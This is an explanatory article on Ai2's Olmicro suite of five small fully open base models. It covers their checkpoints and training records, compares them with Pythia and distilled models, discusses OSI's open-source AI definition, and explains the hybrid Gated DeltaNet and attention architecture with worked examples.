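# Olmicro, Ai2's suite of small fully open language models

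## What Olmicro is and why researchers use model suites

Olmicro is a set of five small language models that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research laboratory in Seattle, released on 30 November 2026. The models have 275 million, 450 million, 810 million, 1.4 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2 trained all five with the same recipe and published them together with the training data, the code and 1,707 copies of the models saved during training. Ai2 released them for research. According to its announcement, *Introducing Olmicro*, researchers had asked for small open models that they could study on modest hardware.

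Olmicro's release opened a week that Ai2 named "Beyond the Model", with four releases in four days. On 1 December, Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* presented an agent for research questions. *Introducing MolmoWeb 2* (Wiggers, 2026) presented agents that operate web pages on 2 December, and *Molmo 3* (Wiggers, 2026) announced a family of vision-language models the next day. Of the four, Olmicro is most directly about training. On its page for the series, Ai2 points out that researchers often get only a model's final weights (the finished values of its parameters), without the data, code or earlier copies that would help them understand how the model developed.

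### Tokens, parameters, steps and checkpoints

Given some text, a language model computes how likely each possible next token is. A token is the unit of text that the model reads and predicts, usually a word or part of one. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tests a range of models on the words "The keys on the cabinet". A competent model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", because the verb agrees with "keys" and not with the nearer word "cabinet". An untrained model can have exactly the same structure, but it spreads its probability roughly evenly over tens of thousands of tokens because its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, are different.

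Training sets those numbers. A training program feeds the model a passage and looks up the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of that probability. If the model gave "are" a probability of 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3; at 0.5 it is about 0.7, and at 1 it is zero. The program then shifts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty. Each adjustment, called a training step, uses a large batch of passages at once.

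A model that has had only this kind of training is called a base model. It continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with another question instead of an answer. All five Olmicro models are base models. Turning one into an assistant or a math problem solver takes further training, called post-training.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one moment of its training. Anyone can load it and test it like a finished model. Resuming the training exactly where it stood also requires the running values of the optimizer, the part of the program that calculates how much to change each parameter. A checkpoint together with those values is a training state.

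### Changing one thing at a time

A researcher can test a single finished model to find out what it does. With checkpoints, the researcher can also run the "keys on the cabinet" test on each saved copy and see at which step the model began to prefer "are". A model suite is a family of models of several sizes that share one recipe, so researchers can also compare results across sizes. With checkpoints for each size, they can run any test at every combination of size and amount of training.

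If researchers assembled such a grid from existing models, with a small one from one company and a larger one from another, the models would also differ in their training text, the order of that text, their internal design and dozens of settings. Any of these might cause a difference in scores. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues measured how the memorization of training text changes with model size, and they had to settle for the GPT-Neo family. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pythia* that these models had trained on slightly different datasets, in different orders, with inconsistent checkpoints. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025), a study of what happens when models learn from machine-generated text, used the Pythia suite because its models share their data and procedure and vary only in parameter count.

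Olmicro's models differ mainly in size, but the larger ones were also trained on more text. Pretraining ranges from 423 billion tokens for the smallest model to 5.07 trillion for the largest, so comparing the finished models does not separate the effect of size from that of training length. To isolate size, researchers have to compare checkpoints with equal token counts. Even then, the small model may be at the end of its training schedule while the large one is near the beginning.

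### Pythia, the model for Olmicro

Ai2 describes Olmicro as bringing Pythia's approach to a newer generation of models. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, released Pythia in 2023 with models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. It trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a large public collection of English text, and once on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicates removed. Within each set, EleutherAI trained every model on the same text in the same order. Each training step used 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, and a full run took 143,000 steps, or roughly 300 billion tokens.

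EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints per model: one before training, then one at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and after that one every 1,000 steps. The crowding at the start is deliberate, since a model changes fastest there. By the count of Biderman and colleagues, the older OPT suite offered 2 checkpoints for its least documented model, BLOOM 8 and GPT-Neo 30. They also put consistency ahead of scores. They used one batch size for every model, four to eight times the usual one for the models below a billion parameters, and they kept a layer arrangement that they expected to hurt the smaller ones. (To their surprise, the models still did about as well as OPT models of equal size.)

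Tigges and colleagues needed this design to study whether models of different sizes learn an ability at the same point in training, and what internal mechanisms they use. They ran four simple tasks on the saved checkpoints of Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. One task tested subject-verb agreement, as in the example with the keys. In another, the model had to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

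Models of different sizes learned each task after a similar number of tokens. Beyond a certain size, which varied with the task, adding parameters did not speed up learning. On the John-and-Mary task, the two largest models learned more slowly than the mid-sized ones, at about the pace of the 160-million-parameter model. In most of the models, components that copy repeated patterns from earlier in the text formed soon after the first 2 billion tokens, and the ability to complete a span of years sensibly ("from the year 1732 to the year 17…") came right after them. These comparisons would mean little if the models had read different texts, because what a model learns from 2 billion tokens depends on which text they come from. Tigges and colleagues wrote that no other suite offered checkpoints at such a variety of scales; they left out Ai2's earlier OLMo models because checkpoints were missing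 at the time.

This result is encouraging for anyone with a small budget, since it suggests that a small model can stand in for a large one. But Tigges and colleagues tested only easy tasks, chosen because even small models could learn them, and nearly all the models ended up at the same level. Pythia also has only one run per size on each version of the data, so a quirk of a single run can be mistaken for an effect of scale. *PolyPythias* (2025) addressed this by adding 45 runs with different random starting points and data orders, bringing the total to ten runs at each of five sizes. It found training largely stable, with some exceptions. Olmicro has a single model at each size, so the same caution applies to it.

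### Where Pythia falls short

Ai2's technical report on Olmicro names four limits of Pythia, which Park (2026), in *Olmicro*, a detailed Korean account of that report, sets out.

The first problem is weak ability. Pythia's largest model, at 12 billion parameters, scores at chance level (25%) on MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions. It solves fewer than 5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. This is the most serious of the four problems for the research that suites are meant to support, because researchers can't study when an ability emerges, or at what size, if no checkpoint of any size has it. Ai2 reports that even Olmicro's 275-million-parameter model answers multiple-choice questions well above chance. That model was trained on about 620 billion tokens, twice as many as the 12-billion-parameter Pythia.

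Pythia's context length, the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once, is 2,048, or a few pages of text, so researchers can't use Pythia to study how a model uses a long document. Olmicro's context length is 64K tokens, about 32 times as long.

The remaining two limits are that Pythia's architecture and training differ from those of many current models. Pythia is a plain transformer, in which every layer uses attention, the mechanism that gives the model direct access to earlier tokens. Olmicro and several other newer families, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5, combine attention with recurrent layers, which carry a fixed-size memory along the text. Pythia also went through only one stage of training, while Olmicro went through three: pretraining on a broad mass of text, mid-training on a smaller curated selection, and an extension to long inputs. Researchers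 therefore can't use Pythia to study what the curated stage contributes or whether it undoes anything.

These last two matter more for some research questions than for others. For work on attention itself, a plain transformer is simpler to study, and researchers still use Pythia despite its age. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (October 2026) uses 27 Pythia checkpoints alongside checkpoints from Ai2's newer OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.

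### Why other models do not fill the gap

Many small models are far more capable than Pythia, but Park notes that most of them are released only as final weights. That rules out experiments that intervene in training, as well as studies that only examine the training data. For instance, Biderman and colleagues tested whether a model is better at arithmetic with numbers that appeared more often in its training text. For each checkpoint, they counted how many times a number had occurred in the text up to that step, and compared the count with the model's accuracy on problems containing that number. They needed the training text, its order and the checkpoints to do this.

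Another obstacle is distillation, a way of training a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Park reports that Ai2's technical report raises it against the small models in two popular families, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) describes the whole Gemma 3 family, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, as pretrained in this way. The report on the preceding generation, *Gemma 2* (2024), gives the quantity that the training makes as small as possible:

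$$L = -\sum_{v} t_v \log s_v$$

Here $v$ ranges over all possible next tokens, and $t_v$ and $s_v$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to each one, based on the text so far. Ordinary training is the special case in which $t_v$ is 1 for the actual next token and 0 for all others. After "The keys on the cabinet", the ordinary target is only "are". A teacher might put 0.7 on "are" and 0.2 on "were", so the student learns from one example that the past tense is also plausible.

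Distillation is a good way to make a strong small model, but it makes the effects of size hard to study. If a student with 4 billion parameters beats one with 1 billion, the larger student may have learned more from the text, or it may have been better able to imitate this particular teacher. Researchers can't tell which from the scores. The student's own training text also wouldn't account for everything it knows, since some of that came indirectly from the teacher's training text.

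Results from the French company Mistral indicate that the teacher's influence is hard to correct for. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter student scored consistently higher after pretraining with the teacher Mistral Small 3.1 than with Mistral Medium 3, although Medium is larger and more capable. For a 3-billion-parameter student, an instruction-tuned teacher gave better results in science and mathematics than its base version, and about equal results on factual knowledge. Researchers therefore cannot correct for a better teacher by subtracting a fixed bonus. Because these experiments varied the teacher but not the student's size, they don't show how much the teacher distorts comparisons across sizes. Ai2's objection still holds, because the confounder exists and outsiders cannot remove it.

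That leaves the fully open families, which come with data, code and checkpoints, but the strong ones start at 7 billion parameters or more. Olmo 3, Ai2's main line, comes in 7 and 32 billion parameters, according to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*. Park lists two others that begin at 7 billion or more: Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, and Apertus, from Swiss public institutions. It is practical to test a finished 7-billion-parameter model, but not to train one again from the start with a single change, as a pretraining experiment requires. According to Park, the technical report estimates that fully training the 275-million-parameter Olmicro takes one day on one machine with eight Nvidia B300 processors, and that the 2.7-billion-parameter model takes 103 such machine-days. Computation grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same text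 as the 2.7-billion one would need something like 270 machine-days, and a fair experiment needs at least two runs.

Ai2 had already narrowed the gap. In spring 2025 it added a model with 1 billion parameters to the OLMo 2 family, which until then had models with 7, 13 and 32 billion. Ai2's page for the model, *OLMo 2 0425 1B*, documents its intermediate checkpoints. The Letter Two's *Ai2 Unveils the Tiniest OLMo 2 Model* (2025) quotes Ai2's hope that it would give "a more complete picture of how our recipe scales". But this gave researchers only one small model, since OLMo 2 has nothing below it and the next size up is seven times as large. Olmicro has five sizes that a university group can afford to train.

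Olmicro spans a narrower range of sizes than Pythia. Its largest model is ten times the size of its smallest, compared with about 170 times for Pythia. Biderman and colleagues listed a range of several orders of magnitude as a defining property of a scientific suite, and one of their results shows why it can matter. They found a link between how often a number occurs in the training text and how well the model calculates with it, but only after 65,000 training steps and only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. The largest Olmicro model is slightly smaller than that. But it was trained on about 17 times as much text as any Pythia model, which may well be enough for the effect to appear, and researchers could look for it in the model's checkpoints.

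## Checking what was released and how open it is

To look for that effect, researchers need the largest model's checkpoints and the text it had been trained on by each checkpoint. Ai2 released both. Its announcement lists the five final models, 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, the training data and code, and evaluation results. Ai2's page for the release week also lists training logs and shorter architecture experiments. Park lists training states as well, and gives the license as Apache 2.0.

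### Checkpoints and training states

The final weights are enough to run the models, test them and train them further on new text. Without the intermediate checkpoints, a researcher who wanted to know when an ability appeared would have to repeat the training and save copies along the way.

Ai2 saved a checkpoint every 1,000 training steps, except in the last stage, long-context extension, where the four smaller models have one every 5,000 steps. How much text lies between two checkpoints depends on the batch size, the number of tokens in one step. The published totals allow an estimate of the average. Pretraining took 10,257 billion tokens for the five models together, by Park's figures. Mid-training added 100 billion for each model, and so did long-context extension. Counting the widely spaced part at a fifth of its length gives

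$$\frac{10{,}257 + 500 + 100 + 400/5}{1{,}707} \approx 6.4$$

billion tokens per 1,000 steps. At that rate each model has about 16 checkpoints from mid-training, and the smaller ones have only about three from long-context extension. The true spacing may differ a good deal from one model to another, since developers often use larger batches for larger models. Anyone who wants to compare two sizes at equal token counts should take the exact batch sizes from the training configuration.

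The even spacing leaves a gap at the start of training. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* uses all eleven of Pythia's checkpoints before step 1,000, but for Olmo 3 it goes straight from step 0 to step 1,000. In Pythia, the components that copy repeated patterns mostly formed soon after 2 billion tokens. If they form at a similar point in Olmicro, they could already be in place at the first checkpoint after the start, though Olmicro's different architecture may change the timing.

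Researchers can fill this gap by rerunning the first 1,000 steps and saving checkpoints more often. For the smallest model, those steps cover 6.4 billion tokens, about 1.5% of pretraining, and take about twenty minutes on one eight-processor machine.

The last checkpoint in a series may also differ from the finished model. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), which followed social bias through every training stage of OLMo 2, reports such a mismatch in the 1-billion-parameter model. The hashes, short fingerprints computed from a file, showed that the main version in the repository did not match the last checkpoint of the mid-training run Ai2 had chosen for it. This may explain some of the difference in performance at the start of post-training. For the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, Ai2 had merged several mid-training runs, so no single series of checkpoints leads up to the finished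 model, and the study had to pick one run to represent the rest. It is worth comparing an Olmicro model's final version with the last checkpoint before plotting the model's progress up to that version.

Without the training states, the optimizer's running averages of recent adjustments would restart from zero, and the first steps of a resumed run would differ from the ones Ai2's run would have taken. An experiment that changes the data at step 50,000 would then involve two changes, the new data and the restart. Restarting the comparison run in the same way helps, but neither run then continues the original. On the page for its *Olmicro* collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Ai2 promises the "full training state" with every intermediate checkpoint.

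The weights alone are enough for some experiments. Park reports that Ai2 lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments to the weights, to zero at the end of each stage. It then started the next stage from those weights with a fresh optimizer. A researcher can do the same when starting a new mid-training run from a pretraining checkpoint.

### Data, code and records

With the training data, researchers can count what a model was trained on, check whether the text included a benchmark's questions, and train again with part of the text removed. They can't do any of this with only a general description of the data. The code specifies the many choices that such descriptions tend to omit, such as how to filter documents or how quickly to lower the learning rate.

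*Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Google team retrained Ai2's 7-billion-parameter model from scratch, covering pretraining and mid-training. The team used Google's own training software and processors, whereas Ai2 had used PyTorch on graphics processors. They report matching the original on the training curve and on held-out measures, which use material kept out of training. They chose Olmo 3 partly because Ai2 had published its data, code, configurations, checkpoints, logs and evaluations. Ai2's team co-wrote the paper, so the work doesn't show that outsiders could do the same from the public files alone. It is still good evidence that Ai2's records for Olmo 3 can be used on quite different equipment, and Olmicro comes with much the same kinds of records.

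Logs are especially useful in a rerun like this because they record a run's progress, so a researcher can see where the new run departs from the old one. With only the two finished models, the researcher would know that something had gone differently but not when. Evaluation outputs are also useful because an average score can hide gains on some questions and losses on others. Without the outputs, a researcher would have to run the benchmarks again to find them.

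All five main models have the same basic design, so comparing them does not show whether another design would have worked better. According to Ai2, the shorter architecture experiments let researchers compare design choices under matched conditions. Without them, researchers would have to train both versions of each design themselves.

### What is missing

Ai2 reports large gains in mathematics from post-training the Olmicro models, but Park found neither the post-trained models nor the post-training code on the release list. Outsiders therefore can't test the improved models and would have to repeat the post-training to check the gains. Ai2's public post-training repository, Open-Instruct, would help with that, but it doesn't replace the exact scripts and the resulting weights.

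Without post-trained versions, Olmicro also can't support studies that compare a model before and after post-training, as other open models can. *Represented but misread* (2026) examines how post-training changes the way models use information they already represent internally. It follows OLMo 2 7B through four checkpoints: the base model, then the versions after training on example answers, after training on preferences between answers, and after reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can verify. It follows the 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 through five. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between models, compares a base model with two later stages in each of seven model families. Olmicro could supply only the base model in either study. Ai2 did release post-trained versions of Olmicro's 7-billion-parameter predecessor, as the model card *OLMo Hybrid 7B* shows.

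The Apache 2.0 license lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the models, including commercially, as long as they keep the required notices. But a model's license does not cover the text it was trained on. Olmo Hybrid's card, for instance, lists Apache 2.0 for the model and names its three training mixtures, but gives no license for them. Web text comes from many writers, and someone who compiles it usually can't grant rights for all of them. Anyone who plans to republish a filtered version of Olmicro's data should first read the terms of each data set.

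### Open-weight, open-source and fully open

People often call a model "open source" when they can download it. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, uses the term more narrowly. It published the first version of its Open Source AI Definition on 28 October 2024. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025), everyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system, and the developer must provide the parameters and the complete code for training and running it. BigDATAwire (2024) reports that this includes the code used to process and filter the data.

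The definition does not demand all the training data. It asks for information detailed enough that a skilled person could build "a substantially equivalent system". In its answers to common questions, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, OSI explains what this means for four classes of data:

- Developers must share data that they may legally pass on.
- They must say where to find data that the public can inspect but that they may not be able to redistribute.
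- They must do the same for data that others can obtain, perhaps for a fee.
- Data that they cannot share, such as medical records, they must describe in detail.

Some critics think a model should be called open source only if its training data is fully accessible, because anything less makes the model harder to reproduce and inspect. OSI replies that this rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche and exclude fields like medicine. It also rejects the comparison between training data and source code, because programmers change a program by editing its source, but people who modify a model don't necessarily go back to its training data.

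OSI has a good case when the goal is to adapt a model. A hospital, for example, can train an existing model further on its own records without seeing the developer's training text. But research on how models learn can require that text. The Pythia study of arithmetic depended on how often each number occurred in the actual training text, and a substantially equivalent collection would give different counts. A model could therefore meet OSI's definition and still be useless for that experiment.

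The definition does not require checkpoints either. OSI's second release candidate lists intermediate checkpoints and the final optimizer state only as examples of what a release might include. Ai2 calls Olmicro "fully open", a term that has no comparable official definition but in practice implies checkpoints as well as data and code.

| | Open-weight release | OSI definition | Olmicro |
|---|---|---|---|
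| Final weights | Included | Required | Five models |
| Training code | Not necessarily | Required | Included |
| Training data | Not necessarily | Shared where lawful, otherwise disclosed or described | Included |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Not necessarily | Optional | 1,707 |
| Optimizer's stored values | Not necessarily | Optional | Included |
| Terms of use | Vary | Must allow use, study, modification and sharing | Apache 2.0 for the models |

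On these criteria, Olmicro appears to meet OSI's definition and to go beyond it by including checkpoints and training states. OSI is unlikely to issue an official verdict because it does not review individual systems, but its volunteers did test the definition on existing models while drafting it. Ai2's original OLMo passed, as did Pythia, Google's T5 and two models from the LLM360 project. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible terms, or both. BLOOM and Falcon would probably have passed with different legal terms.

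A permissive license is not enough either. Under version 1.0 of the definition, even "Open Source weights" must come with the code and data information behind them. Alibaba's Qwen3 probably fails this requirement. *Represented but misread* includes it among six open-weight models, but identifies only the Olmo and Apertus models as open beyond their weights, with known training data. Nvidia has published intermediate checkpoints for Nemotron-Cascade, which was enough for *Coopshift* to compare stages of post-training, but checkpoints alone would not satisfy OSI's requirements for code and data. Because releases vary in so many ways, the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework grades them on three levels instead of passing or failing them.

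### Who still trains fully open models

Few organizations train capable language models from scratch and publish the whole process. Ai2 is one, along with the teams behind Marin and Apertus (now at version 1.5).

Ai2 has released models and software steadily in 2026. In March it published Olmo Hybrid, which Ai2 (2026) describes as a fully open family with 7 billion parameters. Olmo Hybrid introduced the mixture of attention and recurrent layers that Olmicro builds on. On 1 October Ai2 released a new version of its training software. Wiggers (2026), in *Introducing Olmo-core 3*, calls it one of the core systems behind the next generation of Olmo and says it can train models with up to trillions of parameters.

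Eight days later, Ai2 wrote that the next Olmo was "now in pre-training", so the Olmo line was continuing when Olmicro came out. The next Olmo will again combine attention with recurrence. Unlike Olmicro, it will also be a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components and so needs less computation than its total size suggests. Ai2 does not call everything it makes "fully open", however. In the same post, it describes AstaBrief, its model for writing cited scientific reports, as "open-weights".

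## How the layers combine recurrence and attention

Every Olmicro model is a stack of five-layer blocks. The first four layers of each block are Gated DeltaNet layers, which are recurrent and have a fixed-size memory. The fifth is a full-attention layer, which can directly access every earlier token. When Ai2 released Olmo Hybrid, it said it mixed the two types because attention can recall precise details from earlier in a text, while recurrent layers are efficient at tracking something that changes.

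### Full attention

Before the first layer, a language model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and every layer then adds something to that vector. An attention layer computes three more vectors from it. The key identifies the token, the value holds the information it can pass on, and the query determines which keys match. A layer usually does this several times in parallel, with different parameters, in units called heads.

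For the token at position $t$, a head takes the dot product of its query $q_t$ with the key $k_i$ of each token so far, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Dborin (2026), in *You Could Have Come Up With Kimi Delta Attention*, derives several recurrent layers step by step from the standard attention formula:

$$a_{ti} = \frac{\exp(k_i^\top q_t/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(k_j^\top q_t/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_t=\sum_{i\le t} a_{ti}\, v_i$$

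Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key. The fraction, called the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights $a_{ti}$ that add up to 1, and the output $o_t$ is the weighted average of the values $v_i$. If three tokens have scaled scores of 4, 1 and 0, the first gets a weight of 0.94 and the other two share the remaining 0.06. The head's output is then nearly a copy of the first token's value, however far back that token is. In "The keys on the cabinet", a head that gives "keys" a high score at "cabinet" can pass on the fact that the subject is plural.

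Exact recall of this kind takes a lot of memory and computation, because the model has to store every key and value, and the number of comparisons roughly quadruples when the text doubles in length.

Attention also has trouble with state tracking, which means working out the current state of something after a series of changes. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a short program that gives five variables the values 0 to 4 and then reassigns them line by line. The task is to give the final value of one variable. The effect of each line depends on the values left by the previous lines, but an attention head averages over all the lines at once and cannot use the result of one line to process the next. Stacking layers allows some work in sequence, but the number of layers is fixed and the program can be any length.

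The theory behind this uses two classes of problems. TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve for inputs of any length, using a moderate number of simple gates, including gates that take a majority vote. In NC¹, the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. When a transformer predicts a single token, it can solve only problems in TC⁰. Following swaps among five objects is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, so transformers cannot do it for sequences of every length if NC¹ is the larger class. Complexity theorists generally expect that it is, but Merrill and colleagues have to assume it. A transformer can still learn short sequences case by case.

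### A memory of fixed size

Dborin gets from attention to recurrence by leaving out the softmax. The output is then a plain sum, and its terms can be regrouped:

$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t} v_i\,(k_i^\top q_t)=\Big(\sum_{i\le t} v_i k_i^\top\Big)q_t$$

The expression in brackets is a matrix whose size depends on the lengths of the keys and values, not on the length of the text. At each token, the model can add $v_t k_t^\top$ to this matrix and then discard the key and value. Researchers call this linear attention. Its drawback is that the model only adds to the matrix, so if a door in a story is open and later closed, looking up the door returns the sum of both values.

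Gated DeltaNet corrects this by erasing before it writes:

$$S_t=\alpha_t S_{t-1}\,(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^\top)+\beta_t v_t k_t^\top,\qquad y_t=S_t q_t$$

- $S_{t-1}$ is the memory before token $t$, and $S_t$ the memory after it. At the start of the text it is all zeros.
- $k_t$, $v_t$ and $q_t$ are the token's key, value and query, as in attention. The key always has length 1.
- $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory survives. It lets the whole memory fade.
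- $\beta_t$, also between 0 and 1, sets how completely the new value replaces the old one under this key.
- $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Subtracting $k_t k_t^\top$ from it removes whatever lies in the direction of the key.
- $y_t$ is the output.

The layer computes $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ from the token, so the model can learn during training which tokens should overwrite stored values. The name comes from another way of writing the update, in which the layer looks up the value currently stored under the key and adds $\beta_t$ times the difference, or delta, between the new value and the stored one.

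In a small example, the key $(1,0)$ stands for a door and $(0,1)$ for a window, while the value $(1,0)$ means open and $(0,1)$ closed. At first both are open. The left column of the memory then holds the door's value and the right column the window's:

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Next, the story has someone close the door. The key is the door's again and the value is $(0,1)$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=1$, the update is

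$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The multiplication clears the door's column, and the addition writes the new value there. A query for the door now returns $(0,1)$, closed, and a query for the window still returns $(1,0)$, open. Linear attention would have returned $(1,1)$ for the door. With $\beta=0.5$, Gated DeltaNet would have returned $(0.5,0.5)$ for the door, halfway between the old value and the new. With $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=1$, the door's value would be fully updated, but the window's would have shrunk to $(0.9,0)$.

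The example also shows why such a layer is bad at exact recall. Two dimensions have room for only two keys at right angles to each other. Any third key overlaps with at least one of them, so writing under it disturbs what the memory holds for the door or the window. Real layers have much more room, but it is still limited. Each recurrent layer of Olmo Hybrid has 30 heads with keys of 96 entries and values of 192, so its memory holds 552,960 numbers whether the model has read ten tokens or a million. Merrill and colleagues test recall with a program that lists many bits and then asks for one of them by position. A purely recurrent model answered correctly 83% of the time with 64 bits and 68% with 128, where guessing would give 50%. The transformer stayed close to perfect at both lengths.

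Older recurrent networks were also slow to train. They applied a nonlinear function to the memory at every token, so a computer had to process the text one token at a time. The Gated DeltaNet update only multiplies the memory by one matrix and adds another. If the first token turns $S$ into $SM_1+N_1$ and the second does the same with $M_2$ and $N_2$, the result is $SM_1M_2+(N_1M_2+N_2)$, which is a single update of the same form. A training program can therefore combine the updates for a whole stretch of text before computing the memory at the start of that stretch, and can process many stretches in parallel.

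### Doubling β to flip a sign

Olmo Hybrid uses a variant in which the erasing factor can also reverse what is in the memory. In the definition that Merrill and colleagues give, the update is

$$S_t=\alpha_t S_{t-1}\,(I-2\beta_t k_t k_t^\top)+v_t k_t^\top$$

They describe the change as replacing $\beta_t$ with $2\beta_t$, although the term that writes the new value in their formula has no $\beta_t$. Only the erasing factor matters here. The original version multiplies whatever lies in the direction of the key by $1-\beta_t$, a number between 0 and 1, while the variant multiplies it by $1-2\beta_t$, which can fall almost to $-1$. Researchers call this allowing negative eigenvalues.

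A layer that can flip the sign of its memory can track parity, which is whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s. Suppose the memory is a single number, the key is always 1, and an opening token has written a 1 into the memory. For each bit that is 1, the layer sets $\beta$ close to 1 and writes nothing, which multiplies the memory by about $-1$. For each 0, it sets $\beta$ close to 0, which leaves the memory about the same. Over the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the memory goes from 1 to $-1$, $-1$, $1$ and $-1$. The final sign is negative, so the count is odd. The layer also has to keep $\alpha$ close to 1, or the number shrinks toward 0. The original factor couldn't track parity this way because it could shrink the number but not change its sign.

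The variant can also swap two entries. With the key $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $\beta=1$, the two versions of the erasing factor are

$$I-kk^\top=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\[2pt]\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\qquad I-2kk^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the memory of the closed door and the open window by the matrix on the right swaps its columns, so the door is now open and the window closed. The matrix on the left averages the columns, so both end up half open and the memory no longer shows which one was open.

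Merrill and colleagues trained small models on the five-variable program, both with and without negative eigenvalues. With them, the purely recurrent model and the hybrid were nearly perfect at every length they tested, while the transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the program grew. Without them, the recurrent model got 22% right after 128 updates, little better than guessing among five values, and the hybrid got 36%. The training programs included intermediate checks that revealed the current values, so the models had more help than ordinary text would give them. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) reports a similar benefit for a one-layer Gated DeltaNet, which tracked rearrangements of five objects more accurately when $\beta$ could range up to 2 instead of 1.

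Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Moonshot's Kimi Linear all use Gated DeltaNet or a close relative without the change. Olmicro probably has it, since Ai2 presents the architecture as building on Olmo Hybrid, but neither Ai2's announcement nor Park's list of design changes confirms this. Researchers who want to study state tracking in Olmicro can check the setting in the released code first, because the two versions can behave very differently on such tasks.

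### What the mixture adds

Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid model can do more than recall like a transformer and track changes like a recurrent network. They define a task that needs both abilities at once. The input contains a long list of bits and five variables, each holding a position in the list. A series of swaps then exchanges the variables' contents, and the model must give the bit at the position the first variable now holds.

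A transformer cannot follow an unlimited number of swaps (if NC¹ is larger than TC⁰), and a recurrent network cannot hold an unlimited list. A hybrid can do both parts of the task, using its recurrent layers to follow the swaps and then an attention layer to fetch the bit. It can also use attention first to fetch the bits for all five variables, then recurrent layers to carry out the swaps on those bits. In the experiments, the hybrid stayed essentially perfect at all sizes of the task, while the transformer and the recurrent network both got worse. Without negative eigenvalues, the hybrid's accuracy fell to 57% at the largest size, where guessing gives 50%.

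The second proof is more general and allows the model extra blank tokens after the input, which give it more room to compute. With enough of them, a hybrid can solve every problem in NC¹, including evaluating a long logical formula built from "and" and "or". The proof uses David Barrington's 1986 theorem that any problem in NC¹ can be converted into a sequence of swaps among five objects. Attention can do the conversion, and Gated DeltaNet can carry out the swaps.

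These proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training on ordinary text will find them. They also do not show whether a model benefits from switching between the two kinds of layer many times, as Olmicro does, since one switch is enough for the bit-list task. *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) provides some evidence that extra switches can help. On a task suited to attention, then recurrence, then attention again, only the model with its layers in that order reached high accuracy. That work mostly uses a different recurrent layer, Mamba, so the result may not carry over exactly to Olmicro.

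### The comparison with Olmo 3

Ai2 built Olmo Hybrid to test whether any of this helps with real text. Three quarters of the layers in Olmo 3 7B use sliding-window attention, where each token can access only the most recent 4,096 tokens. Ai2 replaced those layers with Gated DeltaNet and kept full attention in every fourth layer. Gated DeltaNet needs more parameters than attention of the same width. To compensate, Ai2 cut the number of heads from 32 to 30 and, according to the model card, the width of the token vectors from 4,096 to 3,840. Olmo Hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters, compared with 6.8 billion for Olmo 3, and trains at about the same speed.

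During pretraining, Olmo Hybrid reached Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU with 49% fewer tokens. On held-out text from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, it reached the same prediction loss with 35% fewer. The scores by type of task were less uniform:

| Task group | Olmo 3 after pretraining | Olmo Hybrid after pretraining | Olmo 3 after mid-training | Olmo Hybrid after mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
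| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Multiple choice, science and technology | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
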